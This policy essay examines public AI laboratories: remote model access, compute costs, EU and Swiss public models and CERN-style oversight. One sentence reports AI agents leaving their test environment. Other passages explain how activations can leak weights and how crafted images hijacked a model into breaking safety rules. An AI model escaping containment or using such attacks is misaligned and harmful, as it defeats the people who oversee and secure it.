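A much larger public facility lets scientists run models, apparently without access to their internal values. In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, launched an inference service for its own scientists and those at eight other national laboratories. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* reports that it runs on three of Argonne's systems, including its largest supercomputer, Aurora. The models include open-weight ones and others built for particular sciences. Scientists use them to analyse data from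 experiments and simulations in fields such as fusion and chemistry. The article mentions no way to read or change the models' internal values.

Argonne's service therefore suits a chemist who wants a model's help, but it is not known to offer what a researcher studying the model itself would need. A public laboratory that restricted access would have to serve both kinds of researcher. Serving the chemist is easier and safer, because a service that returns only text reveals much less about the weights.

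### Would this protect a secret model?

The Fabric does not settle this question, because anyone can download the models it hosts. NDIF says these models, which include versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are all open for public use. People have little reason to steal a model from the Fabric, so the absence of theft would not prove that it can protect weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service does not give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they believe companies could adopt the method while keeping their weights secret.

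Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. This suggests that remote work is good enough for serious research on a secret model, but Garçon's users are employees whom the company has vetted and can dismiss. Outsiders rarely get similar access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

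Caution about outsiders has a technical basis, because activations can reveal weights. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a fixed table of weights, W:

y = Wx

Someone who can see x and y for enough different inputs can find W by solving simultaneous equations. If x contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 sufficiently different examples are enough, apart from rounding errors. Each token supplies one example, so a text of about 3,000 words could reveal one of the model's several hundred tables. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that people with access to activations may be able to recover parts of a model, or even its weights. It suggests that developers reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

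A limit on outgoing data that makes large files slow to steal would also slow this method, because a user has to take out about as many numbers as the table contains. A user could take out less only if they were able to solve for the table on the host's machine and compress the answer first. David Bau, one of the Fabric's developers and an early advocate of public AI, planned to use such a limit. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed setting it so low that stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months. The plan is sensible, but the memo reports no test against a determined thief.

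The limit would also restrict honest researchers, because 1 GB an hour covers the activations for very little text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. Saving all of them at 16 bits takes 1.3 MB per token, so a gigabyte covers about 760 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Bau says researchers should do their analysis on the host's machines and download only the results. That works if the host supplies enough computing power and suitable software. In the German pilot, users complained that the service lacked built-in support for one common way of analysing activations.

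### Work that remains hard

Small add-ons are easy to train on a shared model, but full retraining changes every weight, so each project needs its own copy on the host's machines. Full retraining also needs far more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores several values for each weight during training. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 TB, eight times what it needs to run at 16 bits. A host could support a few such projects at a time.

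The researchers also could not keep a copy of the retrained model or publish it. Miller and colleagues found that people who alter open models often release the results for others to build on. Under controlled access, the next group would have to apply to the same host, which might not have kept the altered version.

Long experiments are difficult for a similar reason. In the Fabric's 2024 design, users took turns on a shared model, which works well for experiments lasting seconds but badly for one lasting a week. Heithoff and colleagues found that a university supercomputer's time-limited sessions did not suit their system, which has to keep a model loaded. A laboratory could reserve machines for long projects, as observatories reserve telescope time. Researchers could use less of that time by first developing an experiment on a small public model, since the same NNsight code works on a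 larger one.

Private data is a harder problem, because a hospital would have to send its records to the host, and the activations it gets back contain information about those records. Some hospitals might trust a public laboratory with records they would not send to a company, especially if the law set strict conditions. Others could not legally send their records to anyone, so they would need a copy of the weights.

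Researchers can repeat an experiment exactly only as long as the host keeps the original model available. A disk that can store a very large model costs a few hundred dollars, but keeping old models ready to run ties up expensive chips and requires someone to maintain the software. A laboratory could retire a model from daily use and reload it on request, but it would have to prove that the reloaded model was the original. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers who use hosted models often cannot verify which version they are testing. A public laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of each file, but an independent inspector would have to check that the machine was running that file.

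Researchers who download the weights may not be able to repeat an experiment exactly either, because different chips and software can change the results. But they can keep the same file for as long as they like, without depending on a host's budget.

The hardest case is research that the host dislikes. Tan and colleagues note that some companies' terms of service restrict independent testing. A public laboratory might have fewer commercial secrets, but evidence that its flagship model was unsafe could still embarrass it. It could cut off a critic just as a company can, and on a shared machine it could also see each experiment before running it.

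Some of this research also looks like an attack. In one paper that Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80 percent of the time. Other images made it break its safety rules or reveal information from the conversation. A host would have good reason to supervise such work on a dangerous model, but that supervision would also let it stop a study whose results it feared. The researchers' independence would then depend largely on who could overrule the host and who decided which researchers to admit. Researchers turned away could still study an older public model without anyone's permission, but their findings might not apply to the newer one inside the laboratory.

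## Can a public laboratory build models near the frontier?

A public laboratory is worth much more if it can train models close to the best in existence, whether it publishes them or keeps them private. A laboratory that trails the frontier by a year has little effect on misuse either way, and it offers little to researchers who want to study the most capable systems.

### One training run

The hardware that LAION asked for in 2023 would still be enough to train most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. LAION wanted 100,000 accelerators. Suppose each performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of their peak and run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

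100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This is more than 500 times what Meta used for its largest LLaMA model, and about 15 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

The 40 percent may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training when they estimated two Chinese companies' costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Those companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 15 percent, the same 90 days would give 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

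Most Claude models needed even less than that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The machine described above would need 29 days for 10^26 operations at 40 percent of its peak, or 77 days at 15 percent.

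"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Mythos and Fable could have used more without contradicting Anthropic's statement. He guesses 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5, the same as the 90-day run. He guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model whose training Anthropic postponed to January, which would occupy LAION's machine for more than 14 months. These are one outsider's guesses, but they suggest that 100,000 chips of the 2023 type would be enough to train this year's best models but not next year's.

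A group of governments could afford the run itself. It would take 216 million chip-hours, which would cost between $320 million and $650 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume.

### Everything before the final run

Before the final training run, a laboratory has to find out what to train. It tries new designs on small models, checks whether the gains persist in larger models, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases.

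Suppose a team has 40 ideas and tests each with 1 percent of the computing planned for the final run. It then tries the best five again, with 10 percent each. By then it has spent 90 percent as much as the final run will cost, without allowing for failed jobs or for a second round of ideas. (The numbers are invented.)

The real proportions are worse. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models:

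| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come partly from documents they filed before selling shares in Hong Kong, so the spending totals are fairly reliable, but the cost of the training runs is much less certain. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost, and without its video models the company's share falls to about 12 percent.

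If a public laboratory needed the same proportions, a 90-day final run would take up 10 to 23 percent of the machine time spent on each model. The laboratory would then finish a model every 13 to 30 months, with no chips left over for users. Over the four years that an AI chip lasts on average, the machine might produce two or three frontier-class models.

At the same proportions, a laboratory planning a $500 million run would need between $2.2 billion and $5.2 billion for computing alone. The European Union or the United States could still afford that, but they would have to budget for much more than the price of one run.

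### Methods that nobody publishes

A newcomer could avoid many of these experiments if it knew which ones had worked, but the leading companies guard that knowledge closely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

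The secrecy matters more because computing power explains less of a model's ability than it once did. Kaplan attributes the modest training figures largely to better methods. Developers measure pretraining, the first stage of training, by loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

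Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149. Radar Digital warns that Anthropic did not run all these evaluations in the same way, so small differences may mean little. The 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is less likely to result from this inconsistency.

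For reinforcement learning, a laboratory needs thousands of tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as broken programs paired with tests that the repaired version must pass. A government cannot buy such tasks as easily as it can buy chips. Companies also learn which tasks to add by seeing where their models fail customers, which a new public laboratory could not do because it would have no customers.

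Public bodies also face tighter limits on data. A company may use copyrighted books and risk a court later ruling against it, but a laboratory answerable to a parliament would find that risk hard to defend, so it would probably start with less text or pay for more of it.

Recruiting staff is another obstacle. When Meta decided in 2025 to catch up at the frontier, it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to some of them. Some scientists would accept less money for public work, as many at CERN do. But a laboratory needs a few dozen people who have already trained very large models, and nearly all of them work for companies that would pay a great deal to keep them.

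### A machine that ages

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. LAION's proposed laboratory would therefore have matched the leading company if governments had built it in nine months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, when Anthropic probably had over a million. A machine that matched OpenAI's in 2023 would by then have had one seventeenth of OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, but an error of a third either way would hardly change the comparison.

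Spending has grown at a similar pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the €30–35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wanted for three years would last about one. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, since Anthropic spends some of the money on serving customers. But revenue from those customers also pays for its next computers, while a public laboratory would have to ask its parliaments for more money.

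This pace is awkward for governments, which usually approve a large scientific machine once, build it over several years and run it for decades. Each year, AI chips give about 30 percent more computing for the same money, according to Epoch AI, so after four years a rival can buy the same capacity for roughly a third of the price. A laboratory that spends its whole budget at the start will open with impressive hardware that is soon outdated. It would do better to buy a share of its chips every year, or to rent them, though rental prices rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

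### Following instead of leading

A public laboratory therefore seems to have almost no chance of leading the field, but following closely is much cheaper. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025, and a year later its GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the best closed models overall. The $216 million leaves out chips that the company owned or leased, and its spending has probably grown since, but the figure is still closer to a large research grant than to OpenAI's budget.

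A lagging company can learn from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of the leaders' products. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. It can also distil a leading model, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu expected companies that learn from the leaders to need fewer experiments, so that final training runs would take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to show much.

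A laboratory run by democratic governments could hardly collect answers from a company's model in breach of its terms of service. It could do so lawfully under Hedlin's proposal that closed laboratories sell the right to distil their models. It could also start from another developer's published model, as many companies do, and come close to the best open-weight models within weeks. But it would then depend on Chinese developers for its base model and would not know what was in the training data, which is a large part of what LAION wanted to change.

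Better ideas can make up for some missing hardware. In a separate essay, Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek: a design that reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Scarce hardware can encourage such ideas, since a laboratory with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But the companies with the most chips can test more ideas, and at larger scale. A public laboratory would be unwise to base its budget on regularly having better ideas than they do.

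The leaders might also slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. If the companies waited at such a limit for a year, a public laboratory a year behind could catch up without spending faster. This is only a proposal, so a government could not plan around it.

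### From a "CERN for AI" to rented computers

Europe has come closest to attempting a large public laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN-like research council in July 2024. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she announced public-private "gigafactories" instead, and described the partnership as akin to a CERN for AI. Each gigafactory would be a data centre with around 100,000 advanced chips, the same number as in LAION's petition. Unlike CERN, which employs scientists and runs a research programme, a gigafactory mainly provides computing to others.

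The research council's closest successor is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute that connects existing groups and helps them find computing, data and staff. Its budget is about a three-hundredth of what the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint proposes, and less than MiniMax spent in a year on research computing alone. RAISE may be a reasonable way to help European scientists use AI, but it isn't an attempt to train a frontier model.

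The planned gigafactories would have much more money. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven. Industry would lead them, the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission expected at least €20 billion more from private investors (era.gv.at, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). Start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities could all use the machines to train or run models.

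Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, noted that only about €1 billion of the money for the gigafactories was committed and that the chips would still be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of the arrangement as a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and puts the investment in each site at €4–5 billion or more. It describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand, which suggests governments would act largely as customers.

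Von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in September 2025, but a year later companies were slower to commit. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The extension suggests that bidders were struggling. The lack of bids is weaker evidence, because firms often submit offers for a project of this size at the last moment and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

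At least one group was still preparing a bid. On 16 November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Under the original timetable, the EU would choose the winners by early 2027, and construction would follow.

Suppose all seven gigafactories are built, each with 100,000 chips as powerful as two and a half H100s. Together the sites would have the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many customers would share them. If governments bought a third of one site's capacity, roughly their share of the planned investment, they could complete the 3 × 10^26 run in a little under four months. The gigafactories could therefore supply enough computing for a serious attempt, but somebody would still have to found the public laboratory.

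### What EUROPA gets

The Commission does sponsor one project to train a large model. It launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 and asked for a model of at least 400 billion parameters. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the model should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The winner would get up to 2.5 percent of the EuroHPC network's computing capacity for one year.

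On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium will build an openly available model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs at the forefront of AI. The Commission calls the model open-source, but the announcement includes no commitment to publish the training data, so the model may turn out to be only open-weight.

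The network's fastest machine, JUPITER in Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Suppose the whole network is worth 40,000 such chips, which is a rough guess. Then 2.5 percent is 1,000 chips. Running for a year at 40 percent of their peak, they would perform:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of 10^26. At the prices used earlier, the computing is worth $13 million to $26 million, close to what Z.ai spent on its final training runs. But Z.ai spent seven times as much on everything else. If EUROPA divided its allotment the same way, only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations would remain for the final run, roughly three times the largest LLaMA. Domyn and its partners can, and will need to, add their own money and machines.

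The allotment also explains why EuroHPC JU recommends a mixture-of-experts design. By the usual rule of thumb, 1.3 × 10^25 operations would train an ordinary 400-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of what comparable models have used. If only 40 billion parameters were active at a time, the same amount of computing would be enough to train on more than 50 trillion tokens.

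Parameter count is a poor measure of ambition. Kimi K3 has seven times the 400 billion parameters that the Commission associates with the world's most advanced systems, and Arcee, an American start-up, has already built a 400-billion-parameter model. EUROPA could still become the best model for Maltese or Estonian, since commercial developers have little reason to concentrate on small languages, but the evidence does not suggest that it will match the best models in general.

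The 24,000 chips in JUPITER, a European supercomputer, amount to about 1.4 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful machines and gives 2027 as the expected date for a second system of its class, Alice Recoque. But that ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in climate models, and companies that build data centres for AI rarely enter it.

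### Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than the EU in that its public institutions have trained and published a large general model themselves. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

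Apertus is open source in the strict sense, because its makers published the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data along with the weights. They excluded from that data websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them, even if the pages had been collected before the owners objected. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English.

The larger version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. In the developers' own tests, it averaged 67.5 percent on six measures of common sense and language understanding before it was trained as an assistant. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, by then just over a year old, averaged 67.3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 69.8. Those tests no longer separated strong models well. Apertus was clearly weaker in mathematics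 and programming, where the leading companies had gained the most from reinforcement learning.

More computing alone would not have closed that gap. DeepSeek's V3, published about eight months before Apertus, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took only about half as many operations as that of Apertus, yet it was a much stronger model. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and a more experienced team, and it was less scrupulous about data. The Swiss team was also pursuing goals that benchmarks don't measure, such as legal compliance and coverage of more than 1,000 languages. Still, this single comparison suggests that a public laboratory with LAION's machine and Apertus's methods would remain some way from the frontier.

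The machine would at least save time:

| Training | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4 hours |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 44 hours |
| EUROPA, whole public allotment | About 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 days |
| GPT-4, Belfield's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 29 days |
| Fable 5, Nesov's guess | 3 × 10^26 | 87 days |
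| Anthropic's postponed model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 14 months |

Unlike many academic model projects, the Swiss project has continued beyond its first release, and version 1.5 of Apertus went online in July 2026. In the same month, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Apertus model of 2025. Apertus may still be the better choice for a Swiss hospital or court that needs a model with a documented origin, but a security agency studying what the most dangerous models can do would learn more from Kimi K3.

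### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

The US government has chosen to partner with a company. On 7 August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and which connects the department's 17 national laboratories.

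The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, the start-up with the 400-billion-parameter model. Arcee develops its own models from data preparation through deployment, so the department does not have to assemble a team from nothing. The department contributes access to scientists and to the records of large experiments, which Arcee lacks.

Universities, national laboratories, companies and non-profits can all offer training material. The U.S. Department of Energy asks for scientific text, code and documentation for the early stages of training, and for worked examples, software and tasks with tests for reinforcement learning. It especially wants scientific work that ordinary AI evaluations cover poorly. For example, a fusion laboratory could supply the steps its staff follow to diagnose a failed experiment, along with a way to check a model's diagnosis. If enough laboratories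 do this, the initiative could obtain training material that no company has, and a model could become excellent at a few kinds of science even if it is ordinary at most things.

Applicants with text or code had one week from the launch to apply and two more to deliver. Those with tasks for the later stages had until 25 August to apply and until 14 September to deliver. The department expected further rounds every three months. Genesis-Science-1 was still in development at the launch, and contributors were to receive early access during that work and credit in the technical report.

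The department runs the selection of contributions, with advice from universities, national laboratories and industry. The review has five stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection for the programme. These stages determine what goes into the model, but the published terms do not specify who decides whether the finished model is safe to release.

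That gap matters because the project's fields include biology. Data that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it alter a virus, and the department has already promised open weights. The department employs many people who know how to handle dangerous information, so it may well test the model carefully before release. But if the testers found a problem, they would be arguing against the department's public commitment to release the weights.

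The initiative may also fall short of open source, because each contributor states how its material may be handled, and some will presumably not let the department republish it.

### Publicly funded models and who keeps them

Apertus is already public, and EUROPA and Genesis-Science-1 are meant to be. Publicly funded laboratories elsewhere have also published their models. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was among the strongest models that anyone could download. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its Intern models.

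None of these programmes trains a frontier model in a government laboratory and restricts it to approved researchers. An intelligence agency might have such a programme, but would be unlikely to announce it. The nearest publicly known example is OpenAI's agreement in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos controls the machine and decides who can use it, but OpenAI trained the model. This is much cheaper than building a model and gives the scientists one that no public programme could have produced, but they depend on OpenAI for the next version.

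Cost probably explains better than principle why public laboratories have published their models. A restricted laboratory is useful only if its models are better than the ones people can already download, so it needs billions of dollars and strong security from the start. A laboratory that publishes its models can be useful at any level of capability. It can serve small languages, document its data or train students, and it does not have to guard the weights. Public models so far have trailed the best open-weight ones, so publishing them has added little risk. Their record is therefore weak evidence that a public laboratory could safely publish frontier models.

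EUROPA may be the first of these projects to train a model that the EU's AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The presumption applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and open-source developers lose most of their exemptions above that threshold. Apertus stayed below it. EUROPA's public computing allotment is just large enough to exceed the threshold if the consortium uses nearly all of it on one model. Its developers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of severe harm from a model that the Commission has already promised to make available to everyone.

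## Who would oversee a public laboratory, and who would get in?

The Commission has promised EUROPA's model to everyone, but someone will still need the authority to withhold it if it proves dangerous. LAION's petition on openPetition proposed giving that authority to "democratically elected institutions in the participating nations". That could mean a parliamentary committee, a board of government delegates or an independent inspector, and each would control different things.

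### How CERN works

Most people who propose a public AI laboratory point to CERN. Twelve European states founded it by a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. Each member state sends up to two delegates to a Council, where it has one vote however much it pays. Contributions depend mainly on national income. The Council approves the research programmes, adopts the budget, publishes audited accounts, and appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory. The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government.

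According to CERN's *Our Governance*, two committees assist the Council. One is made up of scientists, chosen for eminence regardless of nationality, who judge the merit of proposed research. The other is made up of national officials who handle financial matters.

Public control of CERN is indirect. Voters elect a parliament, a government that answers to it picks delegates to CERN, and the delegates choose a Director-General. Outsiders can still follow CERN's work because it publishes its results and accounts.

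Ordinary Council decisions need only a simple majority of the states voting. With 12 members, seven make a quorum, so four votes could be enough, though in practice the Council seeks near-unanimity. That rule is fine for decisions the Council can reverse the next year, but not for publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. An AI laboratory could require two-thirds of all its members to approve a release, and let a smaller group postpone one for a fixed time.

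### What the Commission calls a CERN for AI

The European Commission (2025) has compared its gigafactories to CERN. Von der Leyen promised that they would let all of Europe's scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) also compares RAISE, the Commission's virtual research institute, to CERN.

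Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They list six attributes that made CERN successful and argue that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. The convention itself guarantees less than their list suggests:

| Attribute | What CERN's convention provides | Gigafactories and RAISE |
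|---|---|---|
| A treaty between states | Yes, and every member must accept any amendment | An EU regulation for the gigafactories, research grants for RAISE |
| Independence, with public money only | Staff independent of governments; the laboratory may accept gifts if their conditions fit its purposes | Private partners in the gigafactories |
| One scientific and one political delegate per country | Up to two delegates; the pairing is CERN's practice | States vote on EuroHPC's board; scientists advise RAISE |
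| Large, stable, long-term funding | The Council resets each state's share every three years and votes on the budget | Gigafactory consortia must last at least five years; RAISE is still a pilot |
| One physical centre | "One or more" laboratories | Several sites, and a virtual institute |
| Scientists who visit and then return home | Exchange and training of researchers | Computing for outside users, and links between existing institutes |

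The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows a single gigafactory to spread across several countries. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes a RAISE grant call for a consortium of leading research institutes. The Commission also invited scientists to apply for an academic advisory board that would help steer RAISE, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Advisers have no national vote, so the board resembles CERN's scientific committee more than the CERN Council.

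Hoos and Irgens are right that these programmes are not a CERN. They also stand to benefit from a real one, since CAIRNE's laboratories could expect a large role in it. A treaty alone would not provide everything they admire about CERN, because much of its stability comes from governments that have kept funding it and cooperating for seventy years.

A newer project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), comes closer. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is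 expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI will be a non-profit, but private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). If Telecompaper's total includes that money, most of the funding is private. A non-profit has no shareholders, but partners who could decline to renew their support in 2031 can still influence what it studies and publishes. The founders could limit that influence by giving the partners no vote on whether to release a model.

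The Centre for Future Generations would also keep companies in an advisory role, but unlike Hoos and Irgens, it wants only political representatives on the board, with no scientists. It argues that AI is already political and that a board that looks neutral invites governments to exert influence behind the scenes. Two expert boards would advise the politicians, who would decide strategy and leave daily work to the laboratory's leaders, much as at the European Space Agency.

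The Centre accepts that this risks countries steering money towards their own industries. It also warns that public bodies often audit small expenses thoroughly but don't require anyone to explain why a large programme began. When deciding whether to release a model, the politicians might ignore expert advice because a government wants good news before an election. Publishing the advisers' recommendation whenever the board overrules it, with only the dangerous details removed, would make that harder.

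### What CERN does not have to hide

A laboratory for dangerous models could not operate under CERN's convention as it stands. Under Article II, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Britain's treaty series reproduces the original convention, which has the same wording (FCDO, 1960).

The convention lets a member state refuse to give CERN information if sharing it would harm the state's security, but CERN has no matching right to withhold its own results.

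A restricted laboratory might argue that a model is equipment, and that it can keep the weights and publish its findings, just as CERN publishes what it learns from its particle accelerators without giving them away. This would work for a study of how a model represents grammar, but not for a finding that is itself dangerous, such as a working attack on a hospital network.

The ban on military work would also be hard to keep. Defence ministries have little interest in the Higgs boson, but a model that finds flaws in software is useful to any army. Even if the laboratory took no military contracts, its member states' intelligence agencies would want to use the model, or at least to know what it could do.

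Visitors would need security checks too. Slides from CERN (2017) list about 13,000 associated personnel, mostly from other institutions, compared with roughly 3,200 staff and fellows. If an AI laboratory had as many visitors and each check took ten hours, the checks would take 130,000 hours, or about a year's work for 75 investigators. National agencies would probably do the checking, so governments could quietly exclude a scientist they disliked without instructing the laboratory's staff.

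A treaty is also slow to change. Amending CERN's convention requires written acceptance from every member, while the best hacking models can improve substantially in six months. The Centre for Future Generations sensibly proposes that the members of its laboratory agree on a list of triggers before they have a particular model to argue about. Each trigger would change how the laboratory is run. For example, if a model passed a certain level of ability, staff would need wider security clearance or a release would need another approval.

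The Centre wants secrecy to be the exception. It recommends protecting whistleblowers, publishing safety assessments, and disclosing what models can do even while they are still in training. A programme could be shut down if its staff hid information without a clear security reason. The public would learn a good deal about secret work through these measures, but someone independent would have to see the work itself to check that the public account was accurate.

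### The comparison with biological laboratories

For its most dangerous research, LAION wanted security levels "akin to those used in biological research labs". Biologists use four biosafety levels, which set out how people should work, what equipment they need and how the building should contain an accident:

| Level | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary laboratory hygiene |
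| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited entry, and safety cabinets for work that could create a fine spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows into the room, and cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

In the United States, the scientist in charge uses a national manual to assess the risk and propose a level. For most work with engineered organisms, a committee at the institution then reviews the proposal. National Institutes of Health rules require the committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. European law sorts organisms into four risk groups and sets minimum precautions for each.

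The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. A diagnostic test on a patient's sample may need fewer precautions than growing the same microbe in large quantities. An AI laboratory could similarly treat prompting a model, inspecting its activations and fine-tuning it as different risks.

Deciding which level a new model belongs in would be harder. Doctors already know what Ebola does to people, but nobody knows everything a new model can do until they have tested it. The cautious course would be to start every frontier model at the strictest level and relax the rules as test results come in. This would slow research most in a model's first months, when scientists most want to use it.

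Stolen model weights also spread differently from a virus, because they do nothing until somebody runs them but could reach people on five continents within an hour. A virus can spread without anyone's help, but it usually starts in one place, where doctors can isolate patients and trace their contacts. Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, while a laboratory with valuable weights needs at least as much protection against theft. The comparison works better for a model that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they left their test environment, because containing it means limiting what the model itself can reach.

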